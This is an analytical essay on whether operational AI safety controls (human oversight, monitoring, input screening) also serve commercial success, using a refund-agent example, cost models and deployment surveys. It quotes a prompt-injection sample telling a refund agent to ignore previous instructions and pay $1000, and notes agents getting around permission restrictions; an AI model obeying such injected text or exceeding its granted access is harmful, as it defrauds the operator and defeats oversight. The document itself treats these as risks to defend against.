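# Safety Controls and Commercial Success in AI Deployment

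## The claim, the controls and what counts as success

Operational safety controls are practices that limit or catch harmful behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it is in use. Three matter most here. Human oversight means that a person reviews, approves, corrects or can stop what the system does. Monitoring means that people or software record and check the running system's behaviour, so that someone notices faults and acts on them. Input discipline means controlling what the system is given, through clean data, approved document sources, limited permissions and screening of untrusted text. Many engineers and vendors believe these same practices get an AI system into production, meaning live use by customers or staff rather than a trial. On this view, a competent team would adopt all three just to make the product work, even without a separate safety motive.

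An engineer's blog post, *AI Safety Is Just Production Engineering* (2024), states the claim most bluntly: "Safe systems and reliable systems are built the same way." It advises shipping early with input checks, logging and a review queue, then improving from there. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams from a company that sells the underlying models, recommends human intervention partly as a way to improve a system's performance. *AI as Normal Technology*, a more scholarly essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that market forces will be the main thing keeping people in control: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." The essay leaves room for regulation where market incentives fall short. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took the idea much further in 2021, when he said that safety practices common in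 other engineering professions would be enough even for the gravest risks from AI. His remark is quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post written partly in reply to him.

If the claim is right, a regulator can rely on companies' desire to ship a working product. If it holds only for some controls or some harms, someone has to give companies another reason to adopt the remaining controls or address the remaining harms.

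### One refund agent, three controls

An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, code or web pages. This one reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's refund policy and then calls a function in the payment system that sends the money.

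The shop controls what the agent reads before the agent does any of this. It supplies the current, approved refund policy and keeps old drafts and forum posts out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's guide suggests converting existing policy documents and support scripts into step-by-step instructions, with branches for cases such as a missing order number. The customer's message needs different treatment, because anyone can write anything in it. The guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1000. Several filters check such a message before the refund function runs: a length limit, a list of forbidden patterns, a moderation service and a small model that sorts safe text from unsafe.

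Filters miss things, so the shop also limits what the agent may do. For example, the agent might be able to refund only the order under discussion, and at most $100. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access their task requires. *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, an article in the trade publication CMSWire, distinguishes guardrails, which govern an agent's responses, from permissions, which govern actions such as refunds and discounts. A limit in the payment system holds even if a forged instruction gets past every filter, whereas a limit written in the agent's instructions can fail along with the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, therefore tells its customers to enforce such rules at a gateway, before the agent can act.

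Human oversight covers refunds above $100, which wait until an employee has looked at the order and the message and approved or refused the request. The AWS guidance generalises this into tiers. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions with an operator's knowledge, and needs explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. OpenAI gives similar advice but treats oversight as temporary, recommending it for large refunds and other high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". A shop that follows this advice will eventually remove the approval step, and when it does so depends on what it counts as reliable.

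The shop could instead have a person approve every refund, however small. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this human-in-the-loop control and treats it as one extreme form of oversight. Requiring approval for every action loses much of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer tends to approve actions without really checking them, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. Milder forms of oversight are periodic audits and intervention only when something looks wrong.

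That kind of intervention depends on monitoring. The shop logs every refund, with the message that prompted it and the policy passage the agent used. Software raises an alert if, say, refunds in one hour reach three times the usual total. An employee then reads the log and can switch off the refund function or order a rollback, which means withdrawing a deployed system or returning to an earlier version. Alerts offer no protection unless someone is responsible for responding to them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' views from workshops held by the US standards agency NIST, and one complaint was that the plan for handling an anomaly is often unclear.

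All of these measures save the shop money, which makes the claim attractive. But the alert fires only when the agent pays out too much. If the agent refused refunds that customers were owed, the alert would never fire, and the fault would make the month's accounts look better.

### Four meanings of success

When a survey reports that some share of AI projects "succeeded", the word can have any of four meanings:

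- **Reaching production.** The refund agent goes live.
- **Staying there.** It is still running a year later, without a rollback.
- **Earning money.** It saves more in staff time than the shop spends on the software, on mistaken refunds and on lost customers.
- **Doing no harm to others.** Customers receive what the shop owes them, and their addresses and card details stay private.

A deployment can easily succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. A shop can launch an agent in March and withdraw it in April, or run one at a loss for years because a director likes it. The agent that refuses valid claims may well succeed in the first three senses while failing badly in the fourth. So if a study found that projects with human review reach production more often, we would still know little about whether human review protects customers. Conversely, a slow approval step might protect customers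 very well but ruin the business case.

A firm can assess the first three kinds of success from its own records. The fourth requires information about people outside the firm, and practitioners are much less sure how to get it. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Two of them, whether the system still works as intended and whether its service stays consistent, are directly relevant to keeping it in production. The category for large-scale impacts covers broader effects on people's lives, and workshop participants were still asking how to define "impact".

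### When a firm keeps a control

A simple inequality makes the dispute easier to follow. A firm that looks only at its own profit keeps a control if

V + q·s·L > c

Here V is the extra business that the control brings in a year, for instance from customers who would not buy without it. The cut in the yearly probability of a failure is q. L is the total loss from a failure, whoever suffers it, and s is the share of that loss that the firm bears. The yearly cost of the control is c, which includes the cost of delay as well as wages and software. Society as a whole gains from the control if

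V + q·L > c

The only difference is s. The rest of the loss, (1 − s)·L, is an externality, a cost of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the firm. Factory smoke is the usual example. Leaving V aside, the second inequality is close to the negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, a party is at fault if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

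In an invented example, a control costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of a serious failure by two percentage points (q = 0.02). A failure would cost $50 million in total, of which the firm would bear a fifth (s = 0.2). The control therefore prevents an expected loss of $1 million a year, but only $0.2 million of that is the firm's own.

| | Customers pay little for the control | Customers pay more for it |
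|---|---|---|
| Extra business, V | $0.1m | $0.4m |
| Firm's gain, V + q·s·L | $0.3m | $0.6m |
| Total gain, V + q·L | $1.1m | $1.4m |
| Cost, c | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Firm's decision | Drops it | Keeps it |

The danger is the same in both columns. In the left column, the firm drops a control whose total gain is more than twice its cost, and would keep it only if the firm's share of the loss rose above 40%. In the right column, the engineers' and vendors' claim holds. The firm keeps the control for business reasons, and the public gets $0.8 million a year of protection that the firm did not consider in its decision.

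The rule treats a failure as a single event of fixed size, but a refund limit mostly makes failures smaller. For such a control, q·L should stand for the fall in expected yearly loss. V can also be negative if a control annoys customers or slows them down. Business won from a rival counts fully in the firm's V but adds little or nothing to the total gain. Even if the whole $0.4 million in the right-hand column came from rivals, the total gain would still be $1 million, so the conclusion holds here, though it might not for a showier and less useful control.

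Competition can push firms towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of competing companies that build products on one supplier's AI model. It finds that these companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. The result concerns extra safety training and lower-impact errors, and it assumes that the competing companies lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen. In the terms used above, it describes a market where s is already high.

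There are good reasons to expect s to be lower than that. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave two that apply to any industry: the party at fault may be unable to pay for all the harm, or may never face a lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms from AI are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed senior executives about their security budgets and found that the executives gave little, if any, thought to losses outside the firm.

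*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the extreme case, in which spending on checking AI output collapses towards the feasible minimum as firms' exposure to liability approaches zero. This is slightly too strong as a general forecast, because with s at zero the inequality becomes V > c, so a control that customers will pay for survives. But customers may not pay. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that customers have no reason to pay extra for monitoring unless they buy into it. They also pointed to the cost of thorough monitoring and of keeping a person in the loop, which raises c.

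### Three positions

Those who see the controls as ordinary good engineering expect V and the firm's own share of the losses to exceed c in most cases. Those who think competition leads firms to drop controls expect the cost of delay to grow when rivals ship sooner, while other people bear too much of the loss. A third group holds that reliability and safety overlap only partly. Reliability means how consistently a system does what its operator specified, while safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, including harm to people who are neither the operator nor the customer.

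Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether customers reward a firm for its controls or leave because of them. They also disagree about whether a control still reduces failures once tired people operate it every day. If reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen, q is close to zero and the firm gets almost nothing for paying c. A third dispute is about how much of a loss the firm itself bears, through courts, regulators or departing customers, and whether that happens soon enough to influence a decision about next month's launch.

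L also depends on which failures the shop counts. In the example, it would count a mistaken $1000 refund as a failure, but it might never count a customer who was owed $60 and gave up after a polite refusal.

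## The case that safety controls are ordinary good engineering

An agent that sends refunds to the wrong people is a bad product. Engineers who see safety controls as ordinary good practice argue from cases like this that harmful faults and commercially costly faults mostly have the same causes: an outdated policy document, a misread order number, a forged instruction, or an early mistake that nobody notices until the agent has taken twenty more steps based on it. They conclude that a team removing these causes in order to launch will also remove most of the danger.

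The argument is stronger because small faults are common. Suppose the refund agent makes forty minor errors a week and one disastrous error every few years. The shop pays for a review queue because of the minor errors, since it bears most of their cost. It would probably never pay for one to prevent the disaster alone, which is too rare to budget for. In the inequality V + q·s·L > c, the savings from preventing everyday failures are enough to cover c, so it hardly matters that the firm would bear only a small share of the disaster's cost. If the same queue catches both kinds of error, the public also gets free protection from the disaster.

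### How the controls help a project ship

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. If it opens the wrong order at step two, it may check the policy, calculate the amount and send the money without another mistake, all for the wrong customer. Limiting how many steps the agent can take before a person reviews its work stops such an error from spreading.

The effect is large even for a fairly reliable agent. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one faulty step spoils the task, a 10-step task succeeds 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a 50-step task only 36% of the time. If a person reviews the work after every 10 steps and catches and repairs 80% of the faulty stretches, each stretch ends up correct with a probability of 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18, or about 96%. All five stretches are then correct 83% of the time, with no change to the model.

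More generally, let p be the probability that a step succeeds, k the number of steps between reviews, r the share of faulty stretches that the reviewer repairs, and n the number of stretches. The task succeeds with probability

(p^k + r·(1 − p^k))^n

With r held at 80%, this gives:

| Success per step | Steps in the task | Review after every | Success without review | Success with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
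| 98% | 50 | 10 steps | 36% | 83% |
| 99.8% | 50 | 10 steps | 90% | 98% |
| 99.8% | 500 | 100 steps | 37% | 83% |

If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, review adds only eight percentage points on the same 50-step task, and a firm might reasonably drop it. But if the firm gives the new model tasks ten times as long, review becomes as valuable as before. So better models weaken the business case for oversight only if firms don't also give them longer tasks.

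The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, which is probably not quite true. Failures may cluster in hard cases, so that the agent makes five errors on one complicated order and none on dozens of simple ones. For the same average error rate, clustering means that more whole tasks succeed than the formula predicts, and the agent needs less review. Reviewers' mistakes can also cluster, which makes things worse, because a reviewer who is fooled by one kind of error will keep missing it. If r falls to 20%, as it easily could when people approve work without reading it, the 50-step task succeeds 45% of the time instead of 83%.

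Review also has to be worth the time it takes. For 100 of these 50-step tasks, the firm carries out 500 reviews and finishes about 47 more tasks, or roughly 11 reviews per additional finished task. That is worthwhile if a review takes a minute and a finished task saves an afternoon. It would not be worthwhile for a $60 refund, and the shop would do better to shorten the task.

Monitoring shortens repairs, because repair time includes the time before anyone notices the fault. *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to calculating return on investment from DORA, Google Cloud's research group on software delivery, gives an illustrative example. A company releases 50 changes a year, 5% of them fail, each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, so downtime costs $1 million a year. With AI tools, the company releases 56 changes and 6% fail,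 which raises the cost to $1.34 million. If better monitoring then halved the repair time, the cost would fall to $0.67 million, less than the original $1 million even though the software fails more often.

That example assumes a fault that stops the service, which somebody will notice fairly soon. An agent can also keep answering while its answers get worse. Speakers at a webinar covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) called attention to such silent failures and discussed embedding drift as one cause. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and many agents use embeddings to search a company's documents. When the embeddings gradually stop matching the documents, the agent retrieves the wrong passage without an error message. The panel discussed addressing such failures with continuous evaluation, without which the company learns about the problem from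 its customers.

Input discipline removes causes of failure before the agent starts. This preparation can take much longer than building the agent. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) found that getting an agent into production at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers often depended on earlier work on data, documentation and internal software. Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of teams and systems that it had maintained for years.

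These examples help the engineers' case because companies had commercial reasons to tidy their records long before they had agents, so they had already done part of the work this control requires. The remaining work may also be getting faster, since the company Lovelace told Lorica that AI had cut some data preparation projects from months to days. Lorica warns that most such results come from vendors or from the companies themselves, and a firm that spent two years cleaning its data and then failed would have little reason to publicize it.

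### What teams with deployed agents do

If the controls are part of getting an agent to work, teams with working agents should have adopted them voluntarily. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports how such teams build their agents. The researchers came from three American universities, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and they presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and surveyed 306 practitioners. They kept the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot, and called both groups "deployed".

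Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most 10 steps before a human intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, in which developers set the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but cannot change their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot reach live systems, and ran automated tests on the results.

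Teams also checked the output, most commonly through human evaluation, which 74% of 31 respondents reported using. About half used a second language model as a judge, and every interviewed team that did so also kept human reviewers. In some cases, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the low-scoring answers, and staff checked a random sample of the rest. This takes much less work than reviewing every answer, but it depends on the judge giving low scores to the wrong answers.

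Teams limited what agents could touch in several ways:

- **Read-only access.** Six teams prevented the agent from changing anything. One such agent investigates faults in a company's systems, writes a bug report and proposes a fix, which an engineer then carries out.
- **Sandboxes.** Three teams ran agents in isolated or simulated environments. An agent that converts old code tests its changes on a copy, and the changes reach the real code only after software has verified them.
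- **Wrapper interfaces.** One team built a layer of simplified functions around its production tools. The agent can call those functions and nothing beneath them.
- **Matching permissions.** One team gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it. The team found this hard to enforce, because agents could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

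Pan and colleagues concluded that organisations deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control because control makes the agent reliable, which is very close to what the engineers' position predicts. Many of these teams also had time for a human check. Two-thirds of 53 respondents could wait minutes or longer for an answer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had work that could run in the background. For example, an agent that prepares paperwork overnight can wait until morning for a signature. Builders of voice agents don't have that time, because a caller won't wait in silence while someone approves the next sentence.

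Pan and colleagues advise against reading the study's percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They found interview subjects by snowball sampling, starting with their own professional contacts and working outwards, and companies chose whether to talk. They recruited survey respondents largely through a Berkeley conference, an online course and social media. Respondents could skip any question, so the figure for human evaluation represents about 23 people out of 31. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The researchers also received gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies that sell products in this market.

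The bigger problem is that there is no comparison group of failed projects. *Measuring Agents in Production* did not rank agents by success, so it cannot support the claim in its lay summary on the conference's website that "the best agents are deliberately simple". Perhaps 68% of abandoned agents also stopped within 10 steps, in which case the limit would not distinguish them from the agents that survived. The closest comparison is with the research prototypes in the survey, which ran for many more steps. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams restrict their agents before deployment, but people might equally build prototypes for harder tasks, or the ambitious prototypes might never ship. Settling the question would require following the same projects from prototype to launch, which a single survey cannot do.

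Stronger models have also overtaken the ones that ten interviewed teams said they used, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. A 10-step limit that was sensible for those models might now be needlessly tight. However, some teams found that a newer model broke an agent whose instructions and tests they had built around the old one, and they kept the old model running alongside it. Even with better models, teams still need to test each upgrade and have a way back to the previous version.

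### Security as a by-product

In the interviews, teams put the quality of the agent's output ahead of security, and several thought a restrictive design had already made them secure. For example, an attacker who takes control of an agent that can only read cannot make it delete anything. This makes it harder to call the teams safety-conscious, but it supports the engineers' argument, because the restrictive designs provided protection even though nobody had made it a priority.

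The survey supports the same conclusion, but the numbers are very small. When Pan and colleagues asked 29 respondents for their top challenge, 11 (38%) chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, speed and scalability. Five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. The researchers point out that a low ranking does not mean the problem is solved. The categories are also a poor guide to concern about security, because they group resistance to attack with testing and with connecting the agent to older software.

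Protections that arise as by-products leave gaps. In the same survey, 69% of respondents said that their agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Read-only access does not stop an agent from showing a customer's record to the wrong person. For privacy, interviewed teams relied on contracts that forbid the model supplier to train on their data, but these do not prevent other leaks. Just over half of the surveyed agents served a company's own employees, so mistakes often stayed within the company. Pan and colleagues regard systematic security as an open problem for agents that deal with the public. The design of those agents would have to protect people who had no say in it.

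### Bounded agents in 2026

Company cases from late 2026 suggest that firms still limit agents, though some now restrict the decisions agents can make more than the steps they can take. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate engineering simulations for electricity grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, the documents that assess a borrower, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica took the Duke case from an Amazon announcement and the DBS case from a Google Cloud blog post, and neither supplier has an interest in advertising failures.

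The DBS chain is far longer than 10 steps. If 75 agents worked in sequence, each succeeded 98% of the time and any error spoiled the memo, only 22% of memos would be free of errors. To reach 90%, each agent would have to succeed about 99.86% of the time. The agents may be that good at their narrow jobs, checks inside the chain may catch errors, or the analysts may correct a great deal. In any of these cases, the bank keeps a person at the point where an error would become a bad loan. Banks and utilities probably had someone signing off on such work before they had agents, so keeping that person adds little cost.

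Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, takes a similar approach. Its agents pass sensitive issues such as fraud or passenger safety to humans, but Lyft does not prescribe every step they take. Nick Ung of Lyft told Lorica that overly scripted workflows can leave an agent unable to handle situations its developers did not foresee. A control can therefore lose a firm business if it stops the agent from solving a problem it could otherwise have solved. Limits on an agent's authority avoid some of that loss because they let the agent work out an answer freely and restrict only how it may act on that answer.

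Firms are also finding ways to make controls cheaper. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment, and built a shared platform on which its teams develop and run agents. Teams that share a platform don't each have to build their own access rules, monitoring and tests. The insurance broker MRH Trowe gave about 400 employees access to a governed platform in its first month of production, at a reported cost of roughly $14 per user. At that price, a control is worth having even if it prevents very little harm. The 88% figure is limited evidence for this case, because proofs of concept can fail for many reasons, including lack of demand.

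### Speed and stability in software delivery

Long before AI agents, software teams had a similar argument about whether checks slow a team down or whether good checks speed it up by reducing the time spent repairing damage. DORA has studied this for more than a decade. It measures speed by throughput, meaning how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to go live and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share made only to fix an earlier fault.

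DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and sorted them into seven groups. The two groups with the best delivery results, each a fifth of the sample, combined high throughput with low instability. This is strong evidence that a team can work fast without being careless.

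It is weaker evidence that a particular team can add checks without losing speed. A well-staffed team with modern software may have more checks and more speed than a struggling team and still have to choose between them the day before a launch. About 17% of DORA's respondents were in a group that worked on stable systems, but inefficient processes consumed their effort and they delivered limited value. Another group, 15% of respondents, was stable and did good work, but slowly. Stability is evidently not enough to make a team fast, and some supposed controls are just bureaucracy.

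A trial of AI coding tools at Adidas allows a more direct comparison, because the teams all worked in the same company. Fernando Cornago, who oversees nearly a thousand developers there, described the trial in a book that DORA quotes. Teams reported productivity gains of 20% to 30% if they got fast feedback on their changes and could release software independently. Teams with slow feedback, whose software was tightly bound to the company's central business systems, saw little or no benefit. The fast feedback may well have helped, but the simpler software may have helped too, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

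In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in software delivery throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but heavier AI users still reported more instability. DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm instability does to products or to the people who build them. It was testing the argument that instability does not matter because a fast team can fix its faults before they do much damage.

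These are associations between survey answers, and Google, which funds the research, sells AI tools. DORA's adoption score combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. The heaviest adopters may therefore include the people who check that output least, and lax checking could explain part of the instability. The survey also mostly concerns chat and code completion, since 61% of respondents had never let an AI agent work on code in the background.

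DORA's 2026 guide reuses the 2025 survey and treats the added instability as a temporary effect of learning. DORA expects a recovery but has not yet measured one. The guide recommends automated testing, small batches of changes, and strong version control, which lets a team return to an earlier version. Small batches are the software team's equivalent of a step limit, since each check covers less work and an error has less built on top of it. The survey does not support the guide's inference that developers lose less time to instability than they gain from AI. The guide bases this on the survey's finding of a larger effect on personal effectiveness than on instability, but both effects are on standardised scales, which measure how far survey scores move rather than hours.

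Some firms are already adapting. At Spotify, AI more than doubled the number of code changes that developers merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). More changes bring more chances to break the service, so the company reviewed its quality controls and described changes to its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

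Records from CircleCI, a company that sells automated testing, give a wider view and do not depend on developers' memories. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarises more than 22 million of its customers' automated build and test runs from August 2026. Teams were running more checks on each change than at the start of the year. The success rate on the main version of their code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Better coding models could account for some of the improvement, and CircleCI has a commercial interest in crediting testing. Still, the pattern fits what the engineers' case predicts for reliability.

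Most teams were still not shipping any faster, contrary to what the case predicts. Confident Commit attributes this to people's limited time and attention, since AI has made it very easy to start new work but only a little easier to review a change and combine it with everyone else's. Unfinished changes therefore pile up waiting for review. A firm can shorten that queue by automating more of the checks or by checking less.

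## The case that competition leads firms to drop controls

Checking less shortens a review queue the same day, but the errors that get through may take months to be noticed. People who expect competition to erode safety controls think many firms will drop a control for the quick saving, even when it was worth its cost. The inequality for when a firm keeps a control, V + q·s·L > c, assumes that someone in the firm knows how much the control reduces failures and has a reason to act on it. Research in other industries gives reason to doubt both assumptions, and competition makes this worse by giving teams less time to show results.

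### Rewards for what a firm can measure

Suppose the online shop offers its engineers a bonus for every new type of request that the refund agent can handle by the end of the quarter. The engineers have two tasks: extending the agent and checking its logs for mistakes. The shop can count the new request types, but it can't easily tell how carefully the engineers read the logs.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the effect of such a bonus. An employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. An employee divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and finds an hour of either equally tiring. Without a bonus, the employee still works willingly up to a point and will split the hours however the employer asks. Any bonus, however small, makes the measured task pay better, so the employee spends no time on the unmeasured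 one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use home renovation as an example. Delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner, but renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time. Commercial building contracts often do. They argue that this is because a commercial buyer can specify and check quality, while a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail. A contractor with a bonus for speed would put less effort into both.

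In the model, engineers neglect the unmeasured task completely because effort is assumed to move freely between tasks. Most engineers would read some logs out of professional pride. In the more general version, the effect of the bonus depends on whether the two tasks compete. If time spent reading logs makes it harder to extend the agent, the bonus reduces log reading. If reading logs helps engineers find the requests the agent gets wrong, and so makes the agent easier to extend, the bonus increases log reading. The case for controls as good engineering assumes the second situation. Both sides could be right at different times, because reading logs probably speeds up work over a year but slows it down in the last week before a launch.

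An employer can also split the tasks between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. For the shop, that means paying a reviewer a fixed salary that does not depend on the launch. This protects the control from the bonus scheme, but the firm cannot remove the incentive that comes from the market. Customers and investors can count a firm's features and users much more easily than they can judge how well it reads its logs.

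### Failures that never happen

A month in which a control prevented an incident looks the same as a month in which nothing would have gone wrong anyway. The title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) comes from an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies abandon improvement methods that work.

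Total Quality Management became fashionable in American companies in the 1980s. Repenning and Sterman cite studies in which companies that seriously committed to it outperformed their competitors. Yet fewer than 10% of the thousand largest American companies had a well-developed programme. This weakens the argument that firms will adopt safety controls because they are profitable.

In Repenning and Sterman's explanation, output depends on both hours worked and the capability of the process. When managers demand more, staff first work longer and then take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once because machines and software take time to deteriorate, an interval they call a "grace period". Capability then declines, output falls short again, and managers demand still more work, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability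 trap.

In an invented example, the refund agent's team spends 20% of its time on maintenance, which means updating policy documents, adding tests and reading logs. Monthly output is the share of time not spent on maintenance multiplied by capability, which starts at 1, so the team produces 0.8 units a month. The team then stops all maintenance, and capability falls by 5% a month.

| Months after the cut | Output with maintenance | Output without it |
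|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

A manager who reviews the team after one quarter sees output up by 13%. By the end of the eighth month, the team has lost slightly more output than it gained. After a year it produces a third less than before, and the person who made the cut may have a new job by then.

Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager presses for six more productive hours per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours of extra output and concludes that the staff had been slacking. When capability later falls, the manager applies more pressure. Firms also come to promote the people who rescue troubled projects, so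 their leaders have little experience of preventing trouble.

The companies in these studies bore the full cost of their own defects (s = 1), yet they still failed to keep practices that would have been profitable. The trap should be weaker where faults appear quickly. An outdated returns address in the agent's instructions will bring complaints within days, whereas a worn machine may run for months before it fails. But some AI faults go unnoticed for a very long time, such as a weakness that no attacker has yet tried or a wrongful refusal that customers accept.

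### Drift towards the limit

A firm may also lose a control without anyone deciding to remove it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) draws on decades of research into industrial accidents. It describes three boundaries on work: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push operations away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the safety limit through many small changes that each seem harmless.

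Backup protections can hide this movement. If a plant has several defences against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose the refund agent's input filter, payment check and human reviewer each miss one forged request in ten, independently of each other. If the shop receives 20 forged requests a year, one gets through all three every 50 years on average. The filter team then loosens the filter to stop annoying customers, and it now misses half. A forged request gets through every ten years on average, so the team will probably see nothing wrong. If the payments team makes a similar change, the interval falls to two years. If the reviewers then start to hurry and also miss half, the shop pays out on two or three forged requests a year, and the reviewers will probably get the blame.

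Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry accident. The shipyard had added equipment that affected the ship's stability, and the ship carried overloaded trucks and too many passengers. Operations managers put crews under time pressure and transferred the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure. Each decision saved money or time in one part of the business, but none of the people making these decisions could see the state of all the safety defences.

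His evidence comes from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators look for eroded defences after an accident, but they rarely visit companies under the same pressure that had no accident. The cases therefore show how drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. Chernobyl also belonged to the Soviet state, so drift evidently doesn't require commercial rivals, and a hard production target may be enough.

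Rasmussen's preferred remedy overlaps with good engineering practice. He thought safety campaigns worked only while someone kept up the pressure, and that people tend to use up any extra safety margin. He recommended making the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them, which might also make the work more efficient. The shop could do this by sending test forgeries to each defence separately and publishing how many each one missed. The filter team would then learn the effect of its change within a week instead of waiting ten years for a loss.

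### Rivals who skip precautions

A firm that measures its controls well may still drop them because a rival has done so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level z between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability z and causes a disaster with probability 1 − z. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

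When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the best choice comes from balancing two effects. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth e·z more than losing. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it would now face an additional risk ε of disaster if it did. The effects balance when e·z/µ = 1/n, which gives

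z = µ/(e·n)

with z capped at 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − z:

| Situation | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Skill matters little (µ = 1), high hostility (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Skill matters little (µ = 1), lower hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 3), high hostility (e = 1) | 0% | 40% |

The teams in the top row take these risks even though a disaster would make them lose everything they hoped to win. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the 50% risk rises to 67%, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

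Most firms deploying an agent are not in that position. A shop whose competitor launches a refund agent first might lose a few weeks of savings. If coming second is only a twentieth as bad as a disaster (e = 0.05) and µ is 1, no team cuts precautions until more than 20 teams are competing. The model is more relevant to companies that build the most advanced AI systems and expect a very large prize for being first. In the model, the team that causes a disaster suffers all of the damage. A firm that could leave part of the damage to others would be less careful.

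Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the argument to AI companies more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe safety as a collective action problem in which every company might prefer an industry that takes more care, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Customers only weakly correct this because they can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and so can't pay more for a safer one, which makes V small in the inequality.

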